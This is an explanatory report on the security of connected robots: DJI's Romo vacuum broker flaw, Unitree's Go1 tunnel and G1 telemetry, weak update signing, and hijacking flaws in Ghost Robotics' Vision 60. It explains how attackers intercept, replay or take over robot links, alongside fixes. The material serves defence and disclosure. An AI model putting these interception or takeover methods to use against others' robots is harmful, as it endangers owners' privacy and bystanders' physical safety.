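Sammy Azdoufal wanted to drive his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. With help from Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, he worked out how the DJI app communicates with the company's servers. He then wrote his own app and connected it using his vacuum's token. According to *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries.

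DroneXL (2026) attributes this to DJI's message broker, which had no access controls on individual topics. Any client with a valid token could use a wildcard to subscribe to everyone's messages. Azdoufal could see camera feeds and floor plans and use the microphones. Unlike tokay0, he did not have to take a machine apart.

Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* reports that Azdoufal, given only the 14-digit serial number of a journalist's Romo, found it from another country, saw that it was cleaning the living room with 80% battery left, and produced an accurate map of the home.

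Encryption did not prevent any of this. TechRadar's *Tinkerer accidentally gets access to thousands of DJI Romo robot vacuums* notes that the communications' encryption was intact, while Malwarebytes writes that Azdoufal could see other devices' messages in plaintext. Both can be true because each vacuum encrypts its messages on the way to the broker, which decrypts them and sends them, encrypted again, to whoever has subscribed. An unauthorized subscriber can therefore read them.

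Tom's Hardware counts roughly 6,700 vacuums, while TechSpot counts more than 10,000 devices by including other DJI products, among them Power stations, large home batteries that use the same broker. As in the Shark case, most of these machines were visible to someone who could have done more than observe them. Observation alone is a more serious problem for the Romo than for the Shark vacuums, because anyone who receives messages containing private information learns something about the household without sending a command.

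DJI describes the flaw as a "backend validation issue". In *Security and Continuous Improvement*, it says that its staff found the flaw during a routine review in late January and that two independent researchers later reported it. The patches, which DroneXL dates to 8 and 10 February, installed automatically. Azdoufal later received a $30,000 reward, according to Tom's Hardware. If DJI's account is right, strangers could still reach the vacuums for a week or more after the company found the flaw, but DJI still fixed it much faster than SharkNinja fixed its own.

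DJI also lists three security certifications for the Romo, including one to ETSI EN 303 645, a European standard for connected consumer devices. The company does not say whether the Romo had earned them before the repair, or whether the testers examined the broker's permissions.

### The reach of one stolen credential

A credential's reach is the number of robots a thief could access with it and the number of actions the thief could take. Reach matters because a large fleet can expect some thefts even when each credential is unlikely to be stolen. If a maker has 10,000 robots and each robot's credential has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being extracted in a year, thieves will extract one credential a year on average.

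If each credential opens only its own robot, an average of one robot is exposed. If each credential opens the whole fleet, a single theft is enough to expose all of them. The chance of at least one theft is one minus the chance that every credential stays safe:

P = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 1 − 0.368 ≈ 0.63

The whole fleet therefore has about a 63% chance of being exposed. The table also includes a middle case, similar to Shark's, in which the maker divides the fleet into five regions of 2,000 robots and each credential works throughout its own region.

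| What one credential opens | Chance of at least one theft | Average number of robots exposed | Chance that all 10,000 are exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own robot | 63% | 1 | practically zero |
| Its region (2,000 robots) | 63% | about 1,800 | 0.02% |
| The whole fleet | 63% | about 6,300 | 63% |

Limiting permissions reduces how much a thief can access but doesn't make a credential harder to steal, so the chance of theft is the same in every row. With correctly limited permissions, the chance that more than five robots are exposed in a year is about 6 in 10,000.

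The calculation assumes that every credential is equally likely to be stolen, that thefts are independent, and that all credentials have the same permissions. It also assumes that every robot accepts what the broker delivers and that the maker doesn't notice a theft and cancel the credential. "Exposed" means that the thief could reach a robot, whether or not they try.

Credentials are probably not stolen independently of one another. If thieves always took them in batches of 50, for example by breaking into repair shops, the same average number of stolen credentials would come from far fewer thefts, and the chance that the whole fleet is exposed would fall to about 2%.

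A more serious problem is that an attacker can steal a credential deliberately. Both tokay0 and Azdoufal started with machines they had bought, so their chance of extracting a credential depended on their skill and patience, and was much higher than 1 in 10,000. If credentials carry fleet-wide permissions, the 63% chance of compromise approaches certainty once one capable person takes an interest, whereas correct permissions would give that person access only to a robot they already own.

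This also limits the value of correcting only some credentials. If half the credentials in the example had correct permissions, random theft would have about a 39% chance of exposing the fleet. Someone who buys a robot to attack the others would look for one from the uncorrected half, perhaps second-hand.

No public report shows this fault in a humanoid maker's broker, and Unitree does not publish its topic rules. For a humanoid, the actions a credential allows may matter more than the number of robots it reaches. Reading fault reports from a thousand robots is a privacy problem, but sending them all a movement command could injure people.

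### Why the repair can be quick

A maker can correct an overly broad rule on its server without touching the robots, as Unitree did with its ownership check. On AWS, the maker writes a new version of the rule and marks it as the default, and it then applies to every certificate that uses the rule. Firmware fixes are slower because each robot has to download and install them, and a robot that has been switched off for months will still have the old version when someone turns it on.

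But a strict rule would cut off any older machines that connect under names that don't match their registration. AWS advises makers to check after the change that all the affected devices can still connect, and to return to the previous version if they can't. The risk of cutting off machines may be one reason SharkNinja took more than four months, although the company has not explained the delay. Reissuing the certificates, which tokay0 recommended in March, would take longer.

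Owners can do very little in the meantime. For a Shark vacuum, the only protection was to disconnect it from Wi-Fi, which also turned off its maps and schedules.

Correcting the rule also doesn't undo earlier leaks. Anyone who copied a Wi-Fi password or floor plan before 20 July still has it, and a stolen certificate keeps working for the machine it was issued to until the manufacturer revokes it.

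### Why misuse is hard to see when the server allows it

Security staff often look for refused requests, because a burst of them suggests that someone is probing for access. AWS counts these for each device as "authorisation failures", which, according to *云端指标*, the Chinese version of its page on cloud-side metrics, include refused attempts to publish on a topic without permission. Under an over-broad rule, the broker accepts the request, so the count would not rise even if someone were reading the messages of a million strangers' vacuums.

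Correct permissions therefore help with detection as well as protection. A thief who tried a stolen certificate on other robots would be refused, and the number of refusals would rise.

Makers can also watch for unusual behaviour among permitted requests. AWS suggests monitoring where a device connects from, and the number and size of the messages it receives. CyberInsider reports that tokay0 observed more than 10.5 million messages from about 1.5 million vacuums in 24 hours, or roughly seven per vacuum. His one certificate was receiving about 120 messages a second, which an alarm on message counts ought to catch. An intruder watching a single household would be much harder to notice, because following one more vacuum would add perhaps seven messages to the day's total, which a busy vacuum might receive anyway.

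A better alarm would count how many different robots each credential deals with. If the permissions are correct, that count should always be one, so a second robot deserves attention even if few messages are involved. This requires logs that show which robot made each request. AWS's *Identity and access management* warns that if a device connects under a name other than its registered one, the maker needs a way to match the two before the logs are useful.

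Checking permission rules is simpler than searching traffic. AWS's *Audit* describes a tool that looks for devices sharing one identity and for rules that let one device read or update many others. Makers can schedule it to run regularly, and it can find these problems before an attack. It gives a critical rating to the kind of rule that Shark used, but it isn't publicly known whether SharkNinja ever ran the check. According to its *Cloud-side metrics*, AWS stopped offering its separate behaviour-monitoring feature to new customers on 31 August 2026 but kept the audit, so a new robot maker on AWS needs another way to watch for unusual traffic.

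After an incident, a maker has to work out which of the permitted requests were harmful. DJI says the activity it saw was "primarily" researchers' testing and that it found no evidence of misuse. It has not explained how it distinguished a researcher's requests from a spy's, or who was behind the rest of the activity.

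## The manufacturer's remote access, telemetry and updates

A good permission rule limits each robot's certificate to that robot, but some of the maker's own access has to cover the whole fleet. Its engineers want to know which motors are overheating, and it must be able to replace faulty software on every machine. Some makers also keep a way to connect directly to a customer's robot. Each of these channels depends on a key or password, and anyone who steals it can do what the maker could do through that channel.

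### A tunnel into the Go1 robot dog

Home and office routers normally block connections that start outside the network, so a computer elsewhere on the internet can't connect directly to a robot. A tunnel gets around this with a small program on the robot that connects out to an internet service and keeps the connection open. The service can then link the robot to another computer anywhere in the world, much as if a cable ran between them.

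Unitree built such a tunnel into the Go1, a four-legged robot it released in 2021. Security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published their findings about it in March 2025. According to CyberInsider's *Remote access backdoor discovered in Chinese robot dog Unitree Go1*, all three versions of the robot came with a program for CloudSail, a tunnel service from the Chinese company Zhexi Technology. The program started when the robot booted and connected whenever it had internet access. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), an advisory from the group Austin Hackers Anonymous, adds that the Go1's documentation did not mention the tunnel and that owners had no chance to accept or refuse it.

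With a single management key for Unitree's part of the tunnel network, the researchers could list the connected robots and their internet addresses, open a tunnel to any that were online, use the robot's control page without logging in and watch through its cameras. If the owner had kept the factory password, the researchers could also log in to the onboard computer and from there try to get into other machines on the same network. heise's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover* reports that changing the password may break some of the robot's own scripts, which rely on it.

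According to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs*, the service's records listed 1,919 devices that had connected at some point, but only two were active when the researchers looked. Some of the 1,919 had connected from networks at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon. Someone who stole the key could have accessed very few robots that day, but could have waited for others to come online.

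### Backdoor or stolen key

Makris and Finisterre call the tunnel a backdoor, meaning a way in that the maker leaves without telling the owner. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, links to their report. Unitree rejects that term and calls the problem a vulnerability. Its statement, reprinted in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, says that hackers illegally obtained a management key that the tunnel provider had issued and stored, and that this had nothing to do with Unitree's own security. The company says that it offered the tunnel so customers could steer their robots remotely, and that the Go1 stays offline unless the customer connects it. It also denies hiding anything, arguing that anyone who logs in with the default password can see the files and that the terms on a separate tunnel website mention the risks.

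Both sides agree that the key gave its holder control of the robot and its video. The researchers have the better case on disclosure, because terms on a separate website inform only the people who visit it, and a file on the robot's disk is hardly a notice. The Go1 may well be offline by default, but a customer who connected it to Wi-Fi for another reason also opened the tunnel.

Unitree's claim that someone else was responsible for the key is also hard to accept in full. The company chose a setup where one key opened every connected Go1, and it replaced that key within days of the publication. It is less clear how the key got out, as CyberInsider writes only that the researchers "recovered" it. If they found it on a robot, Unitree had been shipping it to customers.

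The evidence does not show what Unitree intended. In Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, Makris said the tunnel might have been "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming". The researchers found an unfinished payment page for the tunnel, which would fit a paid remote-control service that never launched, although they wondered whether the page was there as an excuse. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' China committee, told Axios that the breach was intentional, but he gives no evidence for this in the quoted statement. No one has shown that criminals or spies used the tunnel, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-2894* (2025) records that the flaw is not on the US list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. This is weak evidence that nobody used it, because owners who did not know about the tunnel had no reason to check for intruders.

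Unitree was slow to act until the findings became public. AHA!'s timeline begins on 2 December 2023, with a Twitter message to the company about a suspected backdoor. The full disclosure came on 21 March 2025, and the key stopped working two days later. Unitree says it changed the key on 24 March and shut down the whole service on 29 March. Two days before the shutdown, AHA! warned that a new key would reopen the tunnel and advised owners to disable the program on the robot. Disabling it is still sensible, because closing the service does not remove the program.

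Unitree says that its later models, including the G1 and H1 humanoids, never used this tunnel. Mayoral-Vilches lists no CloudSail program among those he found running on the G1, which supports the claim for that model. He does list two programs that keep their own permanent connections to Unitree.

### What the G1 reports every five minutes

Telemetry lets a maker spot a weak battery or an overheating joint before it fails, and see whether the same fault appears across the fleet. The G1 has two permanent connections, one that carries status reports for this purpose and one for software updates.

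The connections are encrypted, so someone recording the network traffic would learn little more than its volume and destination. Mayoral-Vilches had full control of his own robot, so he could copy the text before it was encrypted. He did so for ten minutes on 9 September 2025 by monitoring the function that a program uses to pass text to the encryption software.

Each report was about 4.5 kilobytes. It contained the voltage of each battery cell, the battery's charge and temperature, the tilt of the body, the position and temperature of more than 20 joint motors, a list of the robot's programs and whether each was running, and processor, memory and disk use. The robot's configuration sets the 300-second interval.

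The figures for data volume don't agree with each other. Mayoral-Vilches gives rates of 1.03 and 0.39 megabits per second for the two connections, but he also gives totals of 187,378 and 27,301 bytes over the ten minutes. The larger total works out at about 2.5 kilobits per second:

187,378 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 600 seconds ≈ 2,500 bits per second

This is about one four-hundredth of the stated rate of 1.03 megabits per second, at which the robot would have sent about 77 megabytes. The totals are probably more reliable, because network software often estimates a connection's speed during a short burst, which doesn't indicate the average rate. However, two or three status reports add up to at most 14 kilobytes, which leaves more than 170 kilobytes on the main connection unexplained.

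A thief who could read these reports for many robots would know which ones were switched on and when they were moving. For a robot in a shop or a home, that gives a fair idea of when people are around. It is unknown whether one robot's credentials would give access to other robots' reports. Mayoral-Vilches ran an AI agent on the G1 to look for weaknesses, and its findings include login credentials that are the same on all devices and a private key that every program on the robot can read. If the credentials are the same, Unitree's broker could not use them to tell one robot from another. But he deliberately did not log in with them, and elsewhere in the report he credits the G1 with having no hard-coded secrets. Comparing the files from two robots would show whether they share credentials.

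### The claim about sound and video

The stronger press accounts claim that the robots send much more than status reports. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI*, from a threat-intelligence company, states that commercial robots can "covertly exfiltrate audio, video, and spatial data to servers in China". The claim has a basis in the research, since the abstract of Mayoral-Vilches's report lists audio and visual data among what the G1 transmits, but the messages he captured contain neither. In their shorter paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that their "limited telemetry inspection" did not allow them to confirm the claim.

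| Data | What the researchers found on the robot | What they saw leaving it |
|---|---|---|
| Battery, joints, tilt, running programs | Collected continuously | Yes, in the captured reports |
| Sound | Two microphones recording continuously | No |
| Video | Camera running, and software for streaming to Amazon's cloud installed | No |
| Laser-scanner maps and satellite position | Available to the robot's other programs | No |
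| Conversation | Chat program connected to an outside server | The connection, but not its contents |

The measured volume also suggests that the two monitored connections were not used for constant surveillance. Even poor video needs a hundred or more kilobits per second, and ordinary compressed speech needs several. An average of 2.5 kilobits per second is too low for a live feed, but it is enough to send a long transcript or a small photograph in ten minutes.

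This covers one short session, and the robot might behave differently at other times. The G1 is designed to send video when someone opens a remote view, and it has to send something to the chat server to hold a conversation. The studies show that the G1 sends its maker detailed information about its own condition and has the equipment to send much more.

It is also unclear whether the robots send their data to China, as headlines claim. Ammon News' *Unitree humanoid robots send data to China every 5 minutes* gives the correct interval, and Mayoral-Vilches places both servers in China's network infrastructure. But the configuration he printed names one server for China and another for the rest of the world, and an internet address's registration does not always show where the machine is. In its statement on the Go1, Unitree said that its update servers for overseas robots were outside mainland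 China, but it did not mention telemetry.

Besides the missing consent step, Mayoral-Vilches found no privacy notice and no setting that would keep the data on the robot. The G1 gives no light or sound to show that its microphones are on. A search of the robot would not reveal any terms that customers accept in the phone app, so the finding is strongest for bystanders, who never see the app.

Unitree replied on LinkedIn on 29 September 2025. In the passage Ammon News quotes, the company acknowledges "security vulnerabilities and network-related issues", says it has completed most of the fixes and promises to release them soon. The passage does not mention telemetry. According to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, Unitree had stopped answering Makris and Finisterre in July, when they were trying to report a separate Bluetooth flaw.

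### Settings that the owner cannot read

Unitree encrypts the robot's configuration files in its own format, FMX, which makes it harder for an owner to stop the reports by changing the settings. These files control, among other things, which programs run when the robot starts.

FMX has two layers of encryption. The outer layer uses Blowfish, an older cipher, with a 128-bit key that is the same on every G1 the researchers checked. Mayoral-Vilches found the key in the program that uses it after searching for less than 0.02 seconds.

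The inner layer mixes each byte of the file with a byte from a sequence of numbers. Each number follows from the last by a fixed rule, where *A* and *C* are constants:

*X*(n+1) = (*A* × *X*(n) + *C*) mod 2³²

Anyone who knows the starting value can compute the whole sequence. The robot derives that value from its own hardware identifiers, so it differs between robots. There are only about 4.3 billion possible values, which a computer testing a million per second could try in about 72 minutes. Mayoral-Vilches still failed to open the files, because the program appears to apply a further step that he could not reconstruct in more than 500 attempts. The shorter paper's warning that compromising one device exposes the entire fleet is therefore true of the outer key but not yet of the files.

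He gave the G1's security a B+ and called it probably the most elaborate he had seen in a commercial robot. But FMX mainly protects Unitree, by hiding the company's settings from competitors and preventing owners from redirecting or disabling the status reports. A supervising program also restarts any service that someone stops. FMX does less against an intruder who already has root access, since the robot has to decrypt its settings to use them.

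### Why encryption does not prove where an update came from

Software updates are the maker's most powerful channel, because whoever can install one can change anything the robot's software does. The robot therefore needs to verify, using a digital signature, that an update came from its maker and has not been changed since. The maker signs the update and the robot checks the signature, the reverse of what happens when a robot logs in with a certificate.

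1. The maker runs the update file through a hash function, which reduces it to a short fingerprint. Changing even one character of the file produces a completely different fingerprint.

2. The maker uses a private key, which never leaves its own premises, to turn the fingerprint into a signature, and sends the signature with the file.

3. The robot computes the fingerprint of the file it received and uses the maker's public key to check that the signature matches. If it doesn't, the robot refuses to install the file.

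Someone who takes the robot apart will find the public key, but this is harmless because the key can check signatures but not make them.

With shared-key encryption, the same key encrypts and decrypts the update file. Someone who extracts the key from one robot can decrypt an update, change the program and encrypt it again. Another robot that uses the same key will decrypt the altered file without error.

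### CVE-2026-1442

AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442*, published in February 2026, reports that Unitree encrypts its update files with TEA, a small and simple cipher, and that anyone who looks can find the material needed to work out the key. MITRE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), the official record, classes the flaw as a hard-coded cryptographic key. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* rates its severity at 7.8 out of 10.

AHA!'s description of the file format also lists an "MD5 signature", but MD5 is a hash function that uses no secret key. The check will catch a damaged download but not a forged update, because a person who alters the update can compute a new MD5 value and replace the old one.

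AHA! says the flaw appears to affect all of Unitree's current products, which would include the humanoids. The models NVD names include versions of the Go1 and Go2 robot dogs. In September 2025, Mayoral-Vilches's AI agent separately listed unverified update packages among the G1's weaknesses, but he did not test this by installing an altered package.

According to the advisory, there was at the time of its release "no publicly-documented mechanism to subvert the update process" and insert altered firmware without the owner's knowledge. The researchers did publish a tool that exploits the weakness in the file format, but an attacker would still need a way to deliver the forged file to somebody else's robot, for example by taking over Unitree's update server or replacing the file on its way to the robot. The robot may also make some other check, such as comparing the file with a fingerprint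 it received separately from the server. The public descriptions of the format do not show whether it does.

Little seems to have changed since. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2026-1442* (2026) shows that the record was last updated on 11 March 2026, and NVD's entry still carried the caveat in August, with no fix from Unitree. Public databases often lag, so the company may have changed the format without announcing it. If it hasn't, robots are receiving the firmware that reportedly blocks Laflamme's Bluetooth attack in packages whose origin they can't verify.

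Unitree could add proper signatures through an ordinary update, which would have to be sent in the old format one last time. The robots would then need to protect the program that checks the signatures, because an intruder who can replace it can skip the check. Secure boot, in which the chip verifies each piece of software before starting it, is designed to prevent this. Mayoral-Vilches rates the weaknesses around secure boot on the G1's main chip as critical, partly because there is so little public documentation. Unitree also has to stop attackers from sending out an old update that has a genuine signature and a known flaw, which the robots can do by refusing any version older than the one they already have.

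### Fast repair and concentrated control

The best argument for giving the manufacturer remote access is that it can fix faults quickly. Suppose 10,000 humanoids are in use and a fault makes them fall forward when they carry a heavy box. If the manufacturer can install the fix itself, most of the robots could be safe within a day or two. If it has to rely on owners, and the owners of a third of the robots ignore the notice, more than 3,000 robots will still have the fault, endangering people nearby who had no part in that decision.

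The same channel would deliver a malicious update just as quickly. Unlike a robot's certificate, a key that signs updates has to be valid for all the robots that receive them. The maker can only make the key harder to steal and send each update to a small group of robots first, to limit the damage before somebody notices a bad one. Signatures also don't protect against a maker that misuses its access or a government that compels it to.

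These arguments do not support every kind of access equally. Repairing software requires an update channel, and finding a worn motor requires status reports, but neither requires a permanent tunnel to the robot's cameras. Unitree says the Go1's tunnel was only there to demonstrate remote control to customers. A technician who needs to see through a robot's cameras could ask the owner to open a session, which would usually take a few minutes. The delay would matter only if a robot were misbehaving with nobody nearby, and then someone would have to weigh that against the risk of another key leaking.

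Recorded Future advises companies to ask a robot's maker what telemetry it collects, where the data goes and how it manages updates, and to treat a vague answer as a reason not to buy. The advice is good, although Recorded Future illustrates it with a hypothetical munitions factory whose robots send camera and microphone feeds abroad from the first day. This goes beyond what anyone has measured on the G1.

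An owner has fewer options once the robot is in the building. Mayoral-Vilches recommends blocking the G1's connections to Unitree at the firewall, and keeping the robot off the internet altogether at the most sensitive sites. But updates depend on connections to the same servers as the status reports, so following this advice blocks both, and the owner would have to restore the connection to receive the next security fix.

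## Interception and hijacking of the network link

An online robot's traffic crosses a Wi-Fi router, an internet provider's network and often several other companies' networks on its way to the server. An on-path attacker at any of these points can read, change, replay, delay or drop the traffic.

### What interference does to a moving robot

An operator in an office might steer a humanoid along a shop corridor. The robot sends her video, she sends back commands such as "walk forward at half a metre per second", and software on the robot keeps it balanced.

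An attacker who reads this traffic sees whatever the operator sees, and nobody has a reason to suspect it because the robot moves normally. Researchers at the University of León found a weakness of this kind in the A1, an older Unitree robot dog. *Alberto Miguel Diez*, a page about one of the finders in the dbugs vulnerability database, describes how a local attacker could bypass authentication and intercept the robot's camera video. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Unitree Robotics A1* (2023) scores the flaw, CVE-2023-3103, at 8.0 out of 10 and notes that the model was being discontinued.

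Changing a command has a more direct physical effect. Kinetic energy is ½ × mass × speed², so an attacker who triples the speed in a command multiplies the energy of a collision by nine. For the 41-kilogram G1, going from 0.5 to 1.5 metres per second raises it from about 5 joules to 46. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) gives 225 joules for a 50-kilogram four-legged robot running at 3 metres per second, about the same as a 15-kilogram weight dropped from 1.5 metres. A humanoid can release nearly as much by falling over, even from a standstill. If the G1's centre of mass drops by half a metre, it releases about 200 joules. Changing the video can be just as dangerous, because an operator who sees old footage of an empty corridor may walk the robot into somebody with a genuine command.

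An attacker can replay a message by recording it and sending a copy later, and may not need to understand it. An attacker who saw the robot step forward when a particular message was sent could resend that message when a child is standing in front of the robot.

Delay makes the operator react to a scene that has already changed. If an attacker delays the video by 300 milliseconds and the commands by another 300, a robot walking at one metre per second covers an extra 60 centimetres before the operator's stop command takes effect. Sabouri writes that a delay of only 50 milliseconds can make a four-legged robot on stairs miss the moment when a foot has to take its weight. But this would require the remote side to time the individual steps, and robots like the G1 do that on board. Sabouri also gives 50 to 200 milliseconds as acceptable for ordinary handheld controllers, so the two figures probably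 describe different arrangements. Sabouri's survey relies heavily on research into other machines, and Sabouri grades only 15 of its roughly 130 sources as direct tests of four-legged robots.

When the attacker drops the traffic, the operator's stop command never arrives. Whether the robot then stands still, sits down or carries on depends on how its maker programmed it to respond to a lost signal. The attacker can also block traffic in only one direction, so that commands still reach the robot but the operator can't see where it is going.

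### How TLS prevents reading, changing and replaying

TLS is the encryption behind the padlock in a web browser. When a robot opens a TLS connection to a server, the two go through roughly these steps:

1. The robot picks a secret number, computes a public number from it and sends the public one.

2. The server does the same with a secret of its own. It also sends its certificate and a signature over the messages so far, which it makes with the private key that belongs to the certificate.

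3. The robot checks that an authority it recognises signed the certificate, that the certificate names the server it meant to reach and has not expired, and that the server's signature matches. Anyone can copy a certificate, but only the holder of the private key can make the signature.

4. Each side combines its own secret with the other's public number. Both arrive at the same session key, which never crosses the network.

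5. Both sides use this key to encrypt every message and to add a check value, which depends on the key, the content and the message's place in the sequence.

Small numbers show how two sides can reach the same key without sending it. Both use two public values, here 5 and 23, and "mod 23" means the remainder after dividing by 23. If the robot's secret is 7 and the server's is 3:

The robot sends 5⁷ mod 23 = 17, and the server sends 5³ mod 23 = 10.

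The robot computes 10⁷ mod 23 = 14, and the server computes 17³ mod 23 = 14.

An eavesdropper sees only 17 and 10. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secrets by trying every possibility, but real systems use values so large that no publicly known method would find the secrets in a useful amount of time on today's computers.

An attacker without the TLS session key can't read the messages. If the attacker changes one, its check value no longer matches and the robot discards it. The robot also rejects a message replayed within the same session, because its place in the sequence has passed, and one replayed from an earlier session, because that session used a different key. However, TLS 1.3 lets a returning client send data with its first message to save time, and an attacker may be able to replay that data, so movement commands should not be sent this way.

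TLS can't stop an attacker from delaying or dropping traffic, but it does prevent them from removing individual commands unnoticed. If an attacker removed a single "stop" command and let the later commands through, the sequence would no longer match and the connection would end.

In December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged government agencies to speed up their move to newer encryption. According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, AI companies had privately told the US government about previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption. Officials have not named the affected method. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes a joint statement by the NSA and two other bodies saying that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". For robots, recorded video is probably a more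 pressing concern than recorded movement commands. Someone who stores encrypted hospital footage now may be able to decrypt it in ten years, when it could still embarrass a patient but the commands will be useless.

### When a robot skips the certificate check

If the robot skips the checks in step 3, it will complete the rest of the procedure with anyone. Suppose an interceptor sits between the robot and the server and picks the secret number 5. The interceptor sends 5⁵ mod 23 = 20 to both sides, and then shares the key 21 with the robot and the key 19 with the server. The interceptor can now decrypt each message, read or alter it, encrypt it again and pass it on. Both halves of the connection are strongly encrypted, and the robot has no sign that anything is wrong.

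Mutual TLS, in which the robot also proves its identity, would limit such interception. The interceptor doesn't have the robot's private key, so the real server would refuse the connection. But the interceptor could still pose as the server to the robot and send it false instructions.

Developers often switch the certificate check off during testing because no certificate authority has signed their test servers' certificates. If they forget to switch it back on, everything still works normally for customers.

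Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reported in 2025 that the G1 shipped with this check disabled in its WebRTC media client, which streams video, and in the chat program's connection to its server. Mayoral-Vilches's longer report prints the setting, but for a WebSocket client, a program that keeps a long-lived web connection open, rather than the media client. The finding came from an AI agent that he ran on the robot. Neither publication describes anyone using the gap to intercept traffic, so its practical effect remains untested. If the chat connection lacks the check, an interceptor could answer visitors' questions in place of the real server, and perhaps choose one of the movements that the chat program can request.

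There is no public confirmation that Unitree has fixed this flaw. The company's September 2025 statement promised security fixes but did not mention this one. It is unclear whether firmware 1.5.5.0, which reportedly blocks Laflamme's Bluetooth attack, also fixes it. The G1 flaws that Unitree and Laflamme dealt with in 2026 are different. A laboratory with its own G1 could find out by routing the robot's connection to a test server whose certificate the robot should reject. If the robot still connects, the certificate check is still off in that firmware version.

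### How a WebRTC session starts

WebRTC, which carries the G1's remote video and commands, uses a form of TLS but no certificate authority. Two devices that have not connected before find each other and agree on keys through signalling, in which a third party passes messages between them.

1. The app asks the signalling service for a session with a particular robot. For the G1, this goes through Unitree's cloud.

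2. The app and the robot each write a short description of the session. It lists the sound, video and data they want to exchange, and includes a fingerprint of a certificate that the device has made for itself.

3. Each device asks a helper server how its own address looks from the internet, since home routers hide the internal one. It adds this address, and that of a relay server as a fallback, to what it sends the other side.

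4. The signalling service passes these details between the two devices, which try the addresses until they find a pair that connects.

5. Over this new connection, the devices run the TLS-style key exchange. Each compares the other's certificate with the fingerprint it received earlier, and breaks off if they differ.

6. The video, sound and commands then travel under the resulting keys.

The app confirms that it has reached the right robot only by comparing fingerprints. An interceptor who can change the signalling messages can replace both fingerprints with their own. The comparison then succeeds on both sides, and the video passes through the interceptor with both connections still encrypted. The signalling messages therefore need as much protection as the video, even though they contain no pictures or commands.

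A relay server that forwards a properly set-up session sees only encrypted data, so customers don't have to rely on Unitree's promise that its relay doesn't collect the traffic. Whoever runs the signalling service, which for the G1 is Unitree, could still swap the certificate fingerprints. WebRTC doesn't use authority-signed certificates for the video connection, so the disabled certificate check in the media client probably concerns its link to the signalling service. If so, an interceptor on that link could make the same swap.

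An attacker may not need to intercept anything if the signalling service accepts their own request. Mayoral-Vilches found that the G1 runs a local signalling server, which his AI agent listed as unprotected, noting that an attacker could hijack the video stream. Laflamme later discovered that the robot's AES key also opens the signalling channel, which suggests that the channel had some protection by 2026. Either Unitree added it in the meantime or the agent missed it.

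Attackers could also bypass the protection. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), the G1 EDU's firmware up to version 1.5.2 had a service that connected WebRTC to the robot's internal messages without authentication, so an attacker on the same network could send control messages. The AES key was in a file that every program on the robot could read. The researchers who claimed a takeover through Unitree's cloud at 39C3 also criticised the remote-access password. heise's *39C3* reports that this password can often be trivially derived from the serial number. If so, someone who can read a robot's label may be able to work out its password.

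### The Vision 60: control without a login

The clearest public case of hijacking over a network link involves Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot for armed forces and security teams. *Procedimiento de auditoría de ciberseguridad para sistemas autónomos* (Campazas-Vega, Álvarez-Aparicio et al., 2025) reports an audit of one at the University of León. The audit found that operators manage the robot over HTTP, by default without encryption or authentication, and that the app contained fixed login details for the connection.

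About eight months later, Campazas-Vega, Álvarez-Aparicio and Víctor Manuel Charro García reported three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the Vision 60 robot's Android app, described in INCIBE's advisory *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (27 July 2026). An attacker must be on the robot's local network to exploit any of them.

CVE-2026-12989 covers the missing login. Anyone on the robot's Wi-Fi can use its cameras, steer it, manage its positioning and laser sensors, and start, pause or stop it, including with the emergency stop. A robot that halts in the middle of a road, or while carrying something on a slope, can cause an accident.

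INCIBE attributes the flaw to the mobile app, but authentication has to happen on the robot. If the robot answers plain web requests, an attacker doesn't need the app, so a new version of the app that asks for a password would not prevent the attack unless the robot also rejected requests without one.

### A second controller nobody notices

CVE-2026-12990 lets an attacker connect to the robot while the real operator is using it. The robot accepts several sessions at once and doesn't properly check which program is connecting. An attacker with a modified version of the app can bypass the restrictions, receive the live video and partly control the robot. The operator keeps their connection and has no indication that someone else is connected.

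An intruder who secretly watches a military or security robot's video may do more damage than one who gains partial control of the robot. The camera feed from a patrol shows the intruder where the guards are and what they have seen. If the intruder does send commands, the operator sees the robot drift or hesitate and may blame the terrain or a weak signal.

A robot can reasonably allow several sessions at once, since a supervisor may want to watch while somebody else steers. It needs to verify each participant separately, give steering rights to one at a time, and show the operator who else is connected. The app and the robot both have to enforce the steering restriction, because a login would stop an outsider from joining but would not stop a person with a viewing account from steering with a modified app.

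### Locking out the operator

CVE-2026-12991 lets an attacker use the five on-path actions to take over the robot. The messages between the controller and the robot have no cryptographic protection, so the robot can't tell who sent them or whether somebody changed them. An attacker on the local network tricks both devices into sending their traffic through the attacker's computer, then blocks the operator's messages and communicates with the robot directly. According to INCIBE, this disconnects the original controller and prevents the operator from regaining control.

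An attacker who hijacks the link controls the robot's movement, and the operator can't stop the robot from the controller because the emergency stop uses the same link. Unless the robot has another way to stop, someone has to walk up to it and stop it by hand.

Cryptographic protection would prevent the takeover, because the robot would reject the attacker's commands, but the attacker could still disconnect the operator. The robot would then do whatever its maker programmed for a lost signal. That behaviour may still be dangerous, but the maker could plan and test it.

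The Vision 60 needs a login, encryption, and a rule about who may steer it. If the messages after a login have no protection, an attacker can wait for the operator to log in and then take over the session. Encryption without a login would let a stranger open an encrypted session of their own.

### Severity and repair status

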